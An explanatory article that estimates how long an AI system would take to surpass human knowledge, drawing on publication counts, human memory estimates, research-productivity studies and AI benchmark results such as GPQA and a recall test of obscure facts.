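# How long an AI system would need to surpass human knowledge

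## What it would mean for an AI system to know more than humanity

An artificial intelligence (AI) system would surpass human knowledge if it held more verified knowledge than all human experts combined. A claim is verified when it has passed the check its field accepts, such as a proof in mathematics, a replication in psychology, or a trial in medicine. How long a system would need to reach that point is a different question from when machines will reason as well as people. The answer depends on how much people know, how much of it they have written down, how fast a computer can take it in, and how long it takes to find out whether a claim is true. It also depends on whether the standard is matching the best specialist in every field on the published literature or producing more new knowledge than the world's laboratories, which a system could achieve years apart.

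The systems at issue are mostly large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT.

### How a language model comes to know things

A language model starts out knowing nothing. Its developers build a very large mathematical function containing billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and give them random starting values. They collect books, web pages, scientific papers and computer code, and cut all of it into tokens, the units a model reads, each about three quarters of an English word. Then comes pretraining, the first and longest stage. The model receives a run of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program compares this forecast with the token that actually follows, and shifts each parameter a little in the direction that would have made the right token more probable. The usual measure of error is

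loss = −ln p(the token that actually follows)

The loss is about 0.69 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.5, and about 4.6 if it gave a probability of 0.01. The program repeats the step over trillions of tokens.

Training on this kind of prediction stores facts in a model's parameters. Suppose a model must predict the word that follows "The mitral valve lies between the left atrium and the left". A model that has learned only grammar will spread its probability over many nouns, while one that has learned some anatomy will put nearly all of it on "ventricle". The anatomy is stored as a pattern across many parameters that also encode other knowledge, not as an entry in a list of facts, and usually without a record of its source. This is one reason models state falsehoods so fluently, since the same process produces both well-supported answers and plausible guesses.

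After pretraining, developers apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Much of this training changes how the model uses knowledge it has already stored. Where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and large parts of mathematics, reinforcement learning can also produce methods that nobody had written down.

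A model can also read documents at the time of use. A cardiologist may paste in a trial report from this morning and get a competent discussion of it. But the model's parameters don't change, and it retains nothing of the report after the conversation ends unless its developers have added a way to store notes. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, regard this as a workaround. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly a system as broadly capable as a person.) They argue that long inputs are expensive and cannot hold the weeks of accumulated context that some work requires. They also argue that searching a database hides both the model's unreliable access to what its parameters hold and its lack of a memory that updates with experience.

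A fair comparison with human specialists should count what an AI system can look up, since specialists look things up all day. Luuk (2026) offers a workable convention in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. A system's accessible knowledge is whatever it can reach without running new experiments or gaining permissions it did not start with. A trial report on the open web counts, but a locked hospital archive and the result of an experiment nobody has run do not. The convention is generous in one respect, because it counts documents that a system can reach but may not know enough to search for. A system will also miss a connection between two papers in distant fields if nothing prompts it to search for both.

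### Knowledge and intelligence

Luuk uses the same boundary to separate knowledge from intelligence, which people often confuse when they call machines "smart". If two systems have the same accessible knowledge and computing budget, and each produces a ranked list of hypotheses in a field, the more intelligent system in that field is the one whose hypotheses survive testing more often, with higher-ranked hypotheses counting for more. In cardiology, for example, both systems would get the same medical library and each would propose ten molecules worth trying against heart failure. A bigger library would improve both lists by adding knowledge, without making either system more intelligent.

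Luuk also works out how much such intelligence can speed up a search. Let r be the share of available hypotheses that would prove productive, and let β, between 0 and 1, be the probability that a system picks the best one outright instead of picking at random. The chance that a given pick is productive is then

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

and the ratio of π for two systems gives the speed advantage of the better one. With β at 0.9 for one and 0.1 for the other, the advantage is about 1.7 when half the hypotheses are productive, 4.8 when a tenth are, and 8.3 when one in a hundred is. It can never exceed 0.9/0.1, or 9. The limit follows from the assumptions, though. Luuk chooses the values of β and does not measure them in people or machines, and in this model intelligence affects only which hypothesis goes to the test, never how long the test takes. A clever researcher sometimes finds a quicker test.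 What survives the objection is the distinction itself. Catching up with what people know is mainly a matter of acquiring knowledge; adding to it faster than they do calls for good guesses as well, and for time to test them.

### How people divide up what they know

No one knows more than a small fraction of what humanity knows. Henrich (2015), in *The Secret of Our Success*, argues that the species owes its dominance far more to "collective brains", the ability of groups to connect and learn from one another, than to the intelligence of individuals. People alone in the wild often fail to find food or build a shelter, and his cases include lost European explorers. Groups overcome this through cumulative culture. *It's not who you know*, a study of how children copy and invent, divides cumulative culture into innovation, which brings in new ideas and skills, and social learning, which preserves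 them so that each generation can build on the last without rediscovering everything. Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), in *Innovation in the collective brain*, treat innovation itself as a product of the network rather than of a talented few.

As the stock of knowledge grows, it exceeds what one person can learn. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* (Schimmelpfennig, Razek and colleagues, 2022) repeats an example from Mesoudi that students today typically learn no mathematics from after 1900 unless they do a doctorate. Societies respond by specialising, which the paper illustrates with a small model. A group faces M domains of knowledge, and each member has a limited learning capacity b. If everyone studies every domain, each person reaches a depth of only b/M in each. If each person studies one domain, they reach the full depth b, but two members may then have no knowledge in common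 and so struggle to work together. For example, a small town has one general physician, while New York has doctors who treat one part of the kidney and depend on others for everything else.

This also bears on AI, though the model was not meant to address it. A single system that held all M domains at specialist depth would escape the trade-off, because it would not need specialists in different fields, such as cardiology and materials science, to explain their work to each other. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues hold that recombining existing ideas has far more potential for innovation than small improvements or luck, so the gain might be considerable. This remains a conjecture, because a language model also has limited capacity and may not connect two ideas even if it holds both.

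Some knowledge cannot be collected in one place. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, which argues against central economic planning, the economist Hayek (1945) granted that a body of well-chosen experts might command the best scientific knowledge, but not knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". His examples include the shipper who earns a living from the half-empty journeys of tramp steamers and the estate agent who knows of an opening that will be gone next week. Such knowledge is scattered, often contradictory, and soon out of date, and Hayek thought that it could not reach a central authority in statistical form. People still make use of it through prices. When tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and users economise without knowing why. A society can therefore act on knowledge that is not held in full anywhere, and if an AI system tried to learn "everything people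 know", some of the facts would be out of date before they reached it.

A copy of every expert's beliefs would not be enough either, since experts disagree. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) credit scientific, legal and political institutions with turning "mindless mobs into wise crowds". So humanity has procedures for deciding which beliefs to keep, as well as the beliefs themselves.

### Three thresholds, with cardiology as the example

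"Surpassing human knowledge" can refer to at least three achievements.

An AI system meets the **specialist threshold** when it matches a leading specialist in every field on published knowledge. In cardiology, it would have to interpret the major drug trials, know where treatment guidelines conflict, and read difficult case reports as well as the best cardiologists do. The threshold is harder to meet the more finely fields are divided. Electrophysiologists, who treat heart rhythm disorders, know things about arrhythmia that an eminent expert on heart failure does not. With the finest division, the system would have to know each trial as well as the person who ran it.

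A system meets the **collective threshold** when it has everything that human experts know between them, including unwritten knowledge, which is what people know but have not recorded. In cardiology, unwritten knowledge includes the feel of a catheter against a vessel wall, the drug projects that companies dropped without publishing anything, and a rural doctor's sense of which patients will stop taking their tablets once they feel better. Hayek's argument is a reason to restrict the threshold to experts and to knowledge that lasts, because otherwise no system could ever meet it.

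An AI system passes the **discovery threshold** when it adds verified knowledge faster than all human researchers together. New hypotheses about heart failure, for example, would count only once they had passed the checks that cardiologists accept, which for a treatment usually means trials in patients.

The first two thresholds concern a stock of knowledge, and the third concerns the rate of discovery. Suppose, with invented round numbers, that experts worldwide hold a million verified findings and add 50,000 a year. A system that has collected all million and then establishes one more knows more than humanity. If it publishes that finding, human experts can read it and the system loses its lead. To pass the discovery threshold, the system would need to establish more than 50,000 findings in a year. The claim that an AI system "knows more than humanity" could therefore be true of its stock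 of knowledge while human researchers were still producing nearly all new knowledge.

The stock is also a moving target. If the system absorbs v findings a year, while people hold S and add g, then it catches up after

S ÷ (v − g) years

With the same invented figures, a system that absorbs 1,050,000 findings a year would catch up in one year, and one that absorbs 150,000 would take ten. At 50,000 or fewer, it would never catch up.

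A system need not pass the thresholds in order, either. It might out-produce human researchers while lacking the catheter skills and the abandoned drug projects, provided that its discoveries did not depend on them. Something like this has happened on one narrow task. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chemical sequence, and Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, a Google DeepMind paper better known by its subtitle's opening words, "Levels of AGI", rank it above the world's top scientists at that task. AlphaFold has no cardiology at all. (A predicted shape is also still a prediction, and turning it into verified knowledge takes a further step.)

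### How published definitions compare

None of the well-known definitions of advanced AI matches the collective or the discovery threshold, which matters to anyone who wants to use forecasts based on them. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His definition concerns ability and compares the system with individual brains. Bostrom expressly excluded the scientific community because, although it can do things no individual can, it is not an intellect and nobody can converse with it in real time. So a machine could be superintelligent in his sense and still know less than the world's cardiologists do together, at least for a while. Conversely, a system could store everything those cardiologists know but reason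 with it no better than an average doctor.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom gave more consideration to groups. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, he distinguished three forms of superintelligence: speed superintelligence, which thinks as people do but faster; quality superintelligence, which manages intellectual tasks that people cannot; and collective superintelligence, which is made up of many smaller intellects. The collective form is closest to the discovery threshold, since a great many copies of a specialist-level system might together outpace human research. That works best where the research divides into parts that can run side by side, and the copies would have communication overhead of their own.

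Morris and colleagues grade systems by performance, separately for narrow systems and for general ones.

| Level | Performance required | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
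| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| 5, Superhuman | better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish |

The percentiles refer to people who have the skill in question, so on heart disease the comparison would be with people trained in it. Level 4 still falls short of the specialist threshold because, in a profession of 100,000, a thousand people may be better than a system at the 99th percentile. Level 5 exceeds the threshold in performance, since no individual can match such a system, but it also compares the system with people one at a time. The generality requirement is looser too. A general system has to reach its level on most cognitive tasks, while the specialist threshold covers every field, and Morris and colleagues decline to specify what percentage counts as most. They also leave physical tasks, such as using a catheter, out of the requirements.

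Hendrycks and colleagues set a much lower bar for knowledge. They define AGI as matching "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult", and add that they do not mean the combined knowledge of all such adults. They divide cognition into ten abilities, following a standard psychological theory, and give each a tenth of the score. General knowledge is one of the ten, and it covers what most educated people have encountered, such as the final electron acceptor in cellular respiration. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, got nine of the ten available points for general knowledge and none for storing new long-term memories. The memory score is more informative for a time estimate, because a system that cannot retain what it learns in use can gain lasting knowledge only when its developers train it again.

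This definition at least states precisely whom it compares machines with, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, acknowledges. The same paper finds it unclear whether a system meets the definition if it performs only when prompted. This ambiguity matters little for the specialist threshold, which requires only answering questions well, but it matters a great deal for the discovery threshold, because someone has to decide what to investigate. Google's more recent *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also sets out the aspects of human cognition that a general system should match. A date for AGI under any of these definitions is therefore a date when a system would have certain abilities, and estimating from it when a system would know more than humanity takes further assumptions.

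### The stages that take time

A present-day system needs four kinds of work to reach the discovery threshold. The system has to absorb what people have written. Someone has to obtain what people know but have not written down, by asking them, watching them work, or repeating what they did. The claims then need checking, because the literature contains errors and experts make mistakes. Finally, the system has to make its own discoveries, which also need checking.

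The four stages can overlap, so the total time to reach a given threshold lies somewhere between the length of the longest stage it requires and the sum of them all. Developers can train a model on cardiology papers while interviewers talk to cardiologists, and an experiment that tests a new claim often re-tests an old one. Discovery can begin in mathematics long before anybody has recorded the unwritten habits of heart surgeons. As an example with invented figures, the collective threshold might require one year for absorption, six for unwritten knowledge and three for checking. The total would then be six years if the stages overlapped completely and ten if each started only when the previous one ended.

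Where the answer falls in that range depends on serial time, meaning time that extra workers or computers cannot shorten because each step must wait for the one before it. If a trial has to follow its patients for five years, a thousand more copies of the system will not produce the result any sooner. They can run other trials, which raises the number of findings a year.

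## Estimating how much people know and how fast it grows

An estimate of how long an AI system would take to catch up depends on how much people know and how much they add to it each year. Nobody has measured either directly. The usual substitutes for how much people know are the number of scholarly works and the number of bits that people hold in memory. Neither is close to a count of verified findings.

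### Counting scholarly works

OpenAlex (2026), a nonprofit that keeps a free index of research, listed 477 million works at the start of 2026. It had just added 192 million of them from repositories and from DataCite, a registry that mainly covers research data. Without these additions, the total would be about 285 million. According to OpenAlex's launch announcement, the additions include datasets, software and other research objects, so the total covers more than papers.

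Even the journal records include items that aren't contributions to knowledge, such as "paratext" (covers, tables of contents and the like) and retraction notices, which add to the count even though they withdraw findings. SUB Göttingen's *Walden*, a university library's comparison of the index before and after its rewrite, shows increases in articles, paratext and retractions.

Other indexes give different totals. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) used a January 2019 copy of Microsoft Academic that held 212 million publications. About 77 million of these had no document type, which leaves 135 million classified works, including patents. Estimates of the written record of scholarship therefore range from 135 million to 477 million works, depending mostly on what counts as a work.

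These totals don't measure how much knowledge each work contains. In cardiology, a trial that settles whether a drug saves lives counts once, and so does a letter criticizing its statistics. If the trial appears as a conference abstract, a preprint and an article, it may count three times. Unpublished knowledge, such as how a catheter feels in use or what was learned from an abandoned drug project, isn't counted at all. Measuring public text in tokens avoids having to define a work, but it counts a finding again each time someone restates it.

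### Counting what people remember

In principle, bits can also measure unwritten knowledge. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, so a reader who can always pick the right answer from four equally plausible ones has retained two bits. Landauer (1986), in *How Much Do People Remember?*, estimated that a normal adult's memory holds around a billion bits, or 125 megabytes.

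Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes how Landauer estimated the rate at which people store information. Landauer reanalysed his own and other people's experiments, in which volunteers read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables. Minutes or days later they took tests, often multiple-choice, on which even a vague memory would help. Where possible, Landauer corrected for guessing by comparing their scores with those of people who had never seen the material. He then divided the information retained by the time spent studying and got about two bits a second, whatever the material. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that comes to 2.9 billion bits before any forgetting. Landauer also estimated the rate of forgetting.

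He reached the same order of magnitude by other methods, summarised in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition* (Mollica and Piantadosi, 2019). For pictures, he supposed that the brain files each one under a random code, and calculated that the codes must be 10 to 14 bits long for people to recognise pictures as accurately as they do. For vocabulary, he estimated how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each.

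Merkle considers the billion-bit figure accurate only to within a factor of ten and notes that it leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle. That omission matters for the collective threshold because catheter work is the same sort of skill. Landauer's estimate is of how much people remember, not how much a brain could hold, a distinction Landauer (1988) made in the title *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*.

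A more recent calculation by Zheng and Meister (2024) supplies a ceiling. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, they argue that people take in and act on information at about 10 bits a second. For example, an expert typist types 120 words a minute, or two a second. A word has about five characters, and each carries only about one bit because English is so predictable, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second (2 × 5 × 1). Zheng and Meister collected similar rates for very different activities.

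| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |

The rate for reading is well above 10, so the figure is only an order of magnitude. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), a paper on brain implants, explains that it measures only how much uncertainty about a task's outcome a person can remove each second. In typing, for example, pressing a different key counts as information because it changes the text, but pressing the same key harder does not.

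Someone who absorbed 10 bits a second continuously for 100 years would acquire about 30 billion bits. Landauer's estimate is 3% of that, which is plausible because people sleep, daydream and forget. The brain's roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between brain cells, could store 5 × 10¹⁴ bits at 5 bits each. That is half a million times Landauer's estimate, but Zheng and Meister regard it as a vast overestimate even of what the brain could store. They concede that experience might shape the brain through some unconscious route not counted in the 10 bits a second, though they know of no convincing account of one.

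Using bits also has a drawback, because they measure the amount of information and not its value. Recording the order of a shuffled pack of cards takes 226 bits, while recording whether a heart drug prolongs life takes only one, if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

### Allowing for what people know in common

A billion bits for each of eight billion people comes to 8 × 10¹⁸ bits, or 1,000 petabytes. According to *Michael Lesk Asks, "How Much Information is There?"*, an entry on a history website, Michael Lesk of Rutgers University compared the world's recorded information with the "size of all human memory" in 1997. He thought there might be a few thousand petabytes of information altogether.

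The product greatly overstates what humanity knows because it counts the same knowledge again for every person who has it. For example, Mollica and Piantadosi estimate that an adult who knows English has learned about 12.5 million bits of information about the language, nearly all of it about what words mean. Counting a thousand English-speaking cardiologists separately gives 12.5 billion bits, but a system would need to learn English only once to match them.

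Professional knowledge overlaps too, and the total amount of distinct knowledge depends heavily on how it overlaps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 cardiologists each hold 100 million bits of professional knowledge, and that any two of them share about 90% of it. Their memories add up to 100 billion bits, but the amount of distinct knowledge could be any of the following.

| Pattern of overlap | Distinct knowledge (million bits) | Overcount from simple addition |
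|---|---|---|
| All share the same 90 million bits, and each has 10 million that nobody else has | 10,090 | 10-fold |
| All share the same 90 million bits, and 20 people know each item outside that core | 590 | 170-fold |
| Each knows a different, random nine-tenths of a single body of knowledge | 111 | 900-fold |

In the top row, the sum is 90 million plus 1,000 × 10 million. In the middle row, dividing the 10 billion bits outside the core by 20 gives 500 million. In the bottom row, 100 million is nine-tenths of 111 million, and nearly everything in the pool is known to at least one of the thousand people.

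So even if we know that specialists share 90% of what they know, we still can't estimate the total to within a factor of 90. We also need to know how many people hold each of the rarer items. Hayek's shippers and estate agents each knew things that nobody else did, which suggests a high total, but doctors who trained on the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines suggest a low one.

### How fast the literature grows

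Growth is easier to measure than stock, provided that publications stand in for knowledge. Bornmann and colleagues fitted growth curves to four databases at once, with records running from the 17th century to 2018. They found that the cumulative number of publications grew by 4.10% a year. The doubling time follows from

doubling time = ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

which gives 17.3 years.

The number of publications grew by an average of 2.87% a year until the end of the Napoleonic wars, 5.62% during the industrial revolution, and 3.78% between 1881 and 1952, a period with two world wars. Since 1952 it has grown by 5.08% a year, doubling every 14 years. For a forecast, this recent rate is probably a better guide than an average that goes back to the 1600s. Bornmann and colleagues also tried a curve that levels off towards a ceiling, as Derek de Solla Price, a pioneer of the field, had proposed,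 but it fitted the publications as a whole less well than plain exponential growth.

Estimates also depend on method. In *Growth rates of modern science*, an earlier paper with the same main title, Bornmann and Mutz (2014) found three phases, with the growth rate tripling from each to the next. The later paper gives their Web of Science rate for 1980 to 2012 as 2.96% a year, which would mean a doubling in about 24 years. Bornmann and colleagues attribute the difference from their own estimate to the shorter period. But their own rate since 1952 is higher than their long-run average, so the choice of database and of what to count presumably matters too.

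The number of papers probably grows faster than knowledge does. Researchers whose careers depend on publication have a reason to split a project into the smallest pieces a journal will accept. Laboratories also repeat each other's work, sometimes deliberately, and some published results are wrong. If one team reports an effect and another fails to replicate it, the literature has grown by two papers, but people have learned at most that the effect is doubtful. Bornmann and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether more publications bring a matching increase in "actionable knowledge".

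Such waste does not necessarily slow the growth of knowledge. If one paper in five has always added a verified finding, findings have grown at the same rate as papers. They grow more slowly only if the number of verified findings per paper is falling. For example, if the number of new papers rises by 4.1% a year and findings per paper fall by 2%, the number of new findings rises by about 2%. If findings per paper fall by 4%, the number of new findings stays almost constant, and the total grows by a smaller percentage each year.

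### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The best-known evidence on yields comes from economics and concerns researchers instead of papers. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, calculated that doubling the density of computer chips every two years, the regularity known as Moore's Law, takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), sets out the method in detail. They define

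research productivity = growth rate ÷ effective number of researchers

Chip density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year, continuously compounded. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers behind that growth by dividing semiconductor firms' relevant research spending by the average pay of highly educated workers. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The size of the drop depends on which spending is counted, from a factor of 8 in the most conservative version to 352 in one limited to Intel and AMD.

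Research productivity has fallen in other fields as well as in chips. It fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and it declined in more than 85% of the firms that Bloom and colleagues sampled. Across the American economy, research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth, their measure of the output of ideas, has fallen by a little under half. Together these imply that research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. According to the blog Nintil, Boeing and Hünermund later applied the method outside the United States and found the same pattern.

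Estimates of how fast knowledge grows depend on the unit. Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a proportional improvement, so raising a chip's density from 1 to 2 counts the same as raising it from 1 million to 2 million. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects that exponential growth is an odd baseline. After 25 doublings a chip is about 32 million times as dense, so the next doubling adds 32 million times as much density as the first did. Measured by density added per researcher, productivity has risen more than a million-fold. Bloom and colleagues partly concede the point, saying that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

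Subtracting 5% or 7% from the growth rate of the literature would not give the growth rate of knowledge, because those figures come from measures of proportional growth, such as growth in transistor counts, rather than from counts of verified findings. Bloom and colleagues did find that steady proportional progress needed ever more researchers in nearly every case they examined.

### The burden of knowledge

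One explanation is that researchers have more to learn before they can contribute. The economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who co-wrote the chip study) called this the burden of knowledge. In a 2009 paper that Bloom and colleagues summarise, he showed that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams were growing.

If each work has 5,000 words and each character carries one bit, the figure Zheng and Meister use, then 285 million works contain roughly 7 trillion bits. A person reading nonstop at 28 to 45 bits a second would need roughly 5,000 to 8,000 years to read them all. Specialists need to read only a small fraction of these works, but the amount grows unless they narrow their field.

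An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *against the burden of knowledge*, argues that other causes could account for falling research productivity just as well as this explanation does. Ideas may face more obstacles on the way to becoming products, or scientific institutions may be wasting the extra money. Jones's evidence on age and team size is more direct than the productivity figures, but it could also partly reflect longer degrees and changes in how laboratories get funding.

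### Whether AI researchers would lift these limits

AI systems might remove both obstacles. A developer can copy a trained model with everything it has learned, so the copies don't have to relearn it as each new generation of people does. If progress requires ever more researchers, a developer with enough computers can run more copies.

The reply is strongest against the burden of knowledge, because a single training run for any number of copies replaces decades of training per person, although developers have to repeat or extend that run as the literature grows. How much this would speed up discovery depends on why research productivity fell. If the main cause was long training, AI removes it. If the remaining problems are harder, the copies face the same problems. If the cause is grant committees or the difficulty of getting products to market, learning faster does not fix it.

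Chip research is one way to test the claim about numbers. Transistor density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. Suppose AI systems achieved another 21 doublings in 4.3 years instead of 43. Working ten times as fast would take ten times today's research effort at the start and, if each doubling gets harder as it did before, 180 times today's effort by the end. The number of copies would have to grow 18-fold in those 4.3 years, or roughly double every year.

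This assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. Bloom and colleagues also consider that researchers may duplicate one another's work, so that output rises only with the number of researchers to the power of 3/4. The same programme would then take about 22 times today's effort at the start and nearly 390 times by the end. Copies of one model may well duplicate each other's work more than people do, since they have the same training and are likely to have the same ideas.

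Numbers on this scale are not absurd for software, so a large supply of AI researchers could make up for the rising difficulty of research for some years. The difficulty would still rise, and experiments that have to run their course would take just as long. McHale and Oettl (2025) are more cautious in a draft paper on AI in science, where they expect human judgment to remain integral to research and see the nearer-term promise of AI in supporting that judgment. If this September 2025 forecast holds, the number of human scientists would continue to limit the pace of research, however many AI copies were running.

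### Figures to carry forward

The table gives working values for the stock of human knowledge and its growth. The estimate for expert memory assumes ten million experts, each with 100 million bits of professional knowledge, of which 1% to 10% is known to no other expert. All three inputs are guesses, and readers can substitute better ones.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
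| Scholarly works | 135 million | 285 million | 477 million | counted, with different definitions; the low figure dates from 2019 |
| Text of those works, in bits | 3 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² | 1.2 × 10¹³ | 5,000 words per work assumed |
| Distinct knowledge in experts' memories, in bits | 10¹³ | 3 × 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | assumed |
| Annual growth | 2% | 4% | 5% | middle and high from publications; low assumes a falling yield per paper |

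The two rows in bits overlap because experts remember part of what they read, so adding them would count some knowledge twice. The written works are the relevant stock of knowledge for the specialist threshold, and the experts' memories also matter for the collective threshold.

If the stock matches the middle estimate and grows 4% a year, people add about 11 million works a year, and a system has to absorb that many each year to avoid falling further behind. The growth rate hardly affects a system that catches up within a year, but over ten years the stock would grow by 22% at the low rate, 48% at the middle rate and 63% at the high rate.

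## Testing how much of that knowledge current AI systems have

Nobody can test an AI system on 285 million works, so any measurement of the gap has to use a sample. A score of 90% would mean that a system knows 90% of a field only if the questions were drawn at random from it. Test-makers rarely choose questions this way, because they want hard ones with a single answer that is easy to mark. Scores are therefore more useful for comparing a system with people who took the same test, or with an earlier system, than for estimating how much of all human knowledge it has.

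### Expert question sets

GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, contains 448 four-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a web search would not be enough to answer them. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that skilled people from other fields got 34% right, despite spending over half an hour on average with full access to the web. People who had or were working towards a doctorate in the relevant field got 65%, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised in retrospect. When the test came out, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39% on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the 198 hardest questions.

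Pure guessing gives 25%, so the raw scores flatter everybody. If people guess at random whenever they don't know, then

share known = (score − 0.25) ÷ 0.75

which comes to 53% for the experts, 12% for the non-experts and 19% for GPT-4.

The experts' 65% is also the wrong baseline for Diamond. A question entered that subset only if both experts who checked it had answered correctly and most non-experts had not, so those experts automatically have a perfect score on Diamond. A fair baseline would require testing experts who had no part in choosing the questions.

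Scores have climbed quickly since. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, compared the GPQA Diamond results that developers published for 30 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models of the same size, scores rose by about two percentage points a month. At that pace, models of a size that once scored 39% would pass 65% in 13 months and reach 100% in about 30. But a model of a given size can store only a roughly fixed number of facts, so much of this gain probably comes from better reasoning with facts the models already had. Training on material close to the test could also account for some of it.

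Humanity's Last Exam is another set of expert-level academic questions, from the Center for AI Safety, the company Scale AI and a consortium of contributors. Li counts it among the tests on which leading models are approaching the highest achievable score. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse announced that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which cites that announcement, offers a corrected version and sets aside the questions that remain in dispute.

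If 30% of the official answers are wrong, a chemist who answered every question correctly would score about 70%. A model that scored 85% on the uncorrected questions must have given some of the same wrong answers as the answer key, perhaps because it had seen them in training.

### Recall of obscure facts

Li designed Incompressible Knowledge Probes to measure recall with as little reasoning as possible. A model can't deduce that the medical journal *Cancer* first appeared in 1948 the way it can work out a sum it has never seen, so it knows the date only if the date is stored in its parameters.

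The test has 1,400 questions, 200 in each of seven tiers of obscurity. GPT-5 wrote 401 of them, but about 82% of the questions it proposed fell in the two easiest tiers, even when Li asked for harder ones. The difficult questions therefore come from outside sources, with 557 from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and 345 from computer scientists' publication records. Li added the other 97, many by hand, to balance the easier tiers.

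Six reference models of increasing capacity determine the tiers. A question belongs to tier 3, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not. Tier 7 holds the questions that all six got wrong. Li discarded questions that a weaker reference model got right and a stronger one got wrong, since these were probably ambiguous. The question about the capital of Norway is in tier 1, the one about the first year of *Cancer* is in tier 4, and the one about which river the Bolshaya Khopa in northern Russia flows into is in tier 7. For the computer scientists, a model gets full marks for naming the person's subfield plus a paper, system, institution or co-author, and half marks for the subfield alone.

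Li first published the test in April 2026, and a revised version leaves out 89 questions that had ambiguous names or errors in the answer key. Wrong answers and "I don't know" both score zero, so the score for a tier is essentially the percentage right, and the overall score is the average of the seven tiers. Every model in the table got 99% or 100% in tiers 1 and 2.

| Model | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 5 | Tier 6 | Tier 7 | Overall |
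|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 98% | 98% | 94% | 72% | 22% | 83.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99% | 94% | 91% | 60% | 20% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99% | 95% | 82% | 58% | 22% | 79.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% | 96% | 84% | 46% | 18% | 77.3% |
| Grok-4 | 97% | 94% | 88% | 41% | 17% | 76.6% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 97% | 82% | 67% | 26% | 9% | 68.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94% | 81% | 41% | 13% | 5% | 61.9% |

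The best models know nearly everything down to tier 5 but miss about four in five questions in tier 7. Tier 7 consists of questions that other models had already failed, and some of the right answers there are lucky guesses, so GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 22% is not an estimate of how many obscure facts it knows in general.

To relate recall to size, Li fitted a line to 93 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

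overall accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀(parameters in billions)

A model with 100 billion parameters should score about 56%, and one ten times as large about 72%. Li also used the line in reverse to estimate the undisclosed sizes of commercial models. The estimate for GPT-5.5, which scored 82.6%, is 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90% prediction interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The high end is especially uncertain, since few open models have a trillion parameters or more.

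The most useful result for a time estimate is how fast recall has improved among models of the same size. Li added release dates for 100 open models from September 2023 to June 2026 and found a gain of 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so the true gain could easily be zero. On reasoning tests, researchers have reported a "Densing Law", in which capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. If recall had followed the same law, it would have risen by about 1.29 points a month.

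Nearly three years of better training methods did not measurably increase the number of obscure facts in an open model of a given size. The leading models now know more, but probably because they are larger. On Li's line, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5 Pro corresponds to an eightfold or ninefold increase in size. Extending the line to 100% would be a mistake, though. Among the open models, tier 7 scores rise by only 2.2 points for each tenfold increase in size, and at that rate going from 22% to 50% would take almost 13 tenfold increases. If scores in each tier follow an S-curve, as they do in Li's own model, the rise would speed up once models were large enough.

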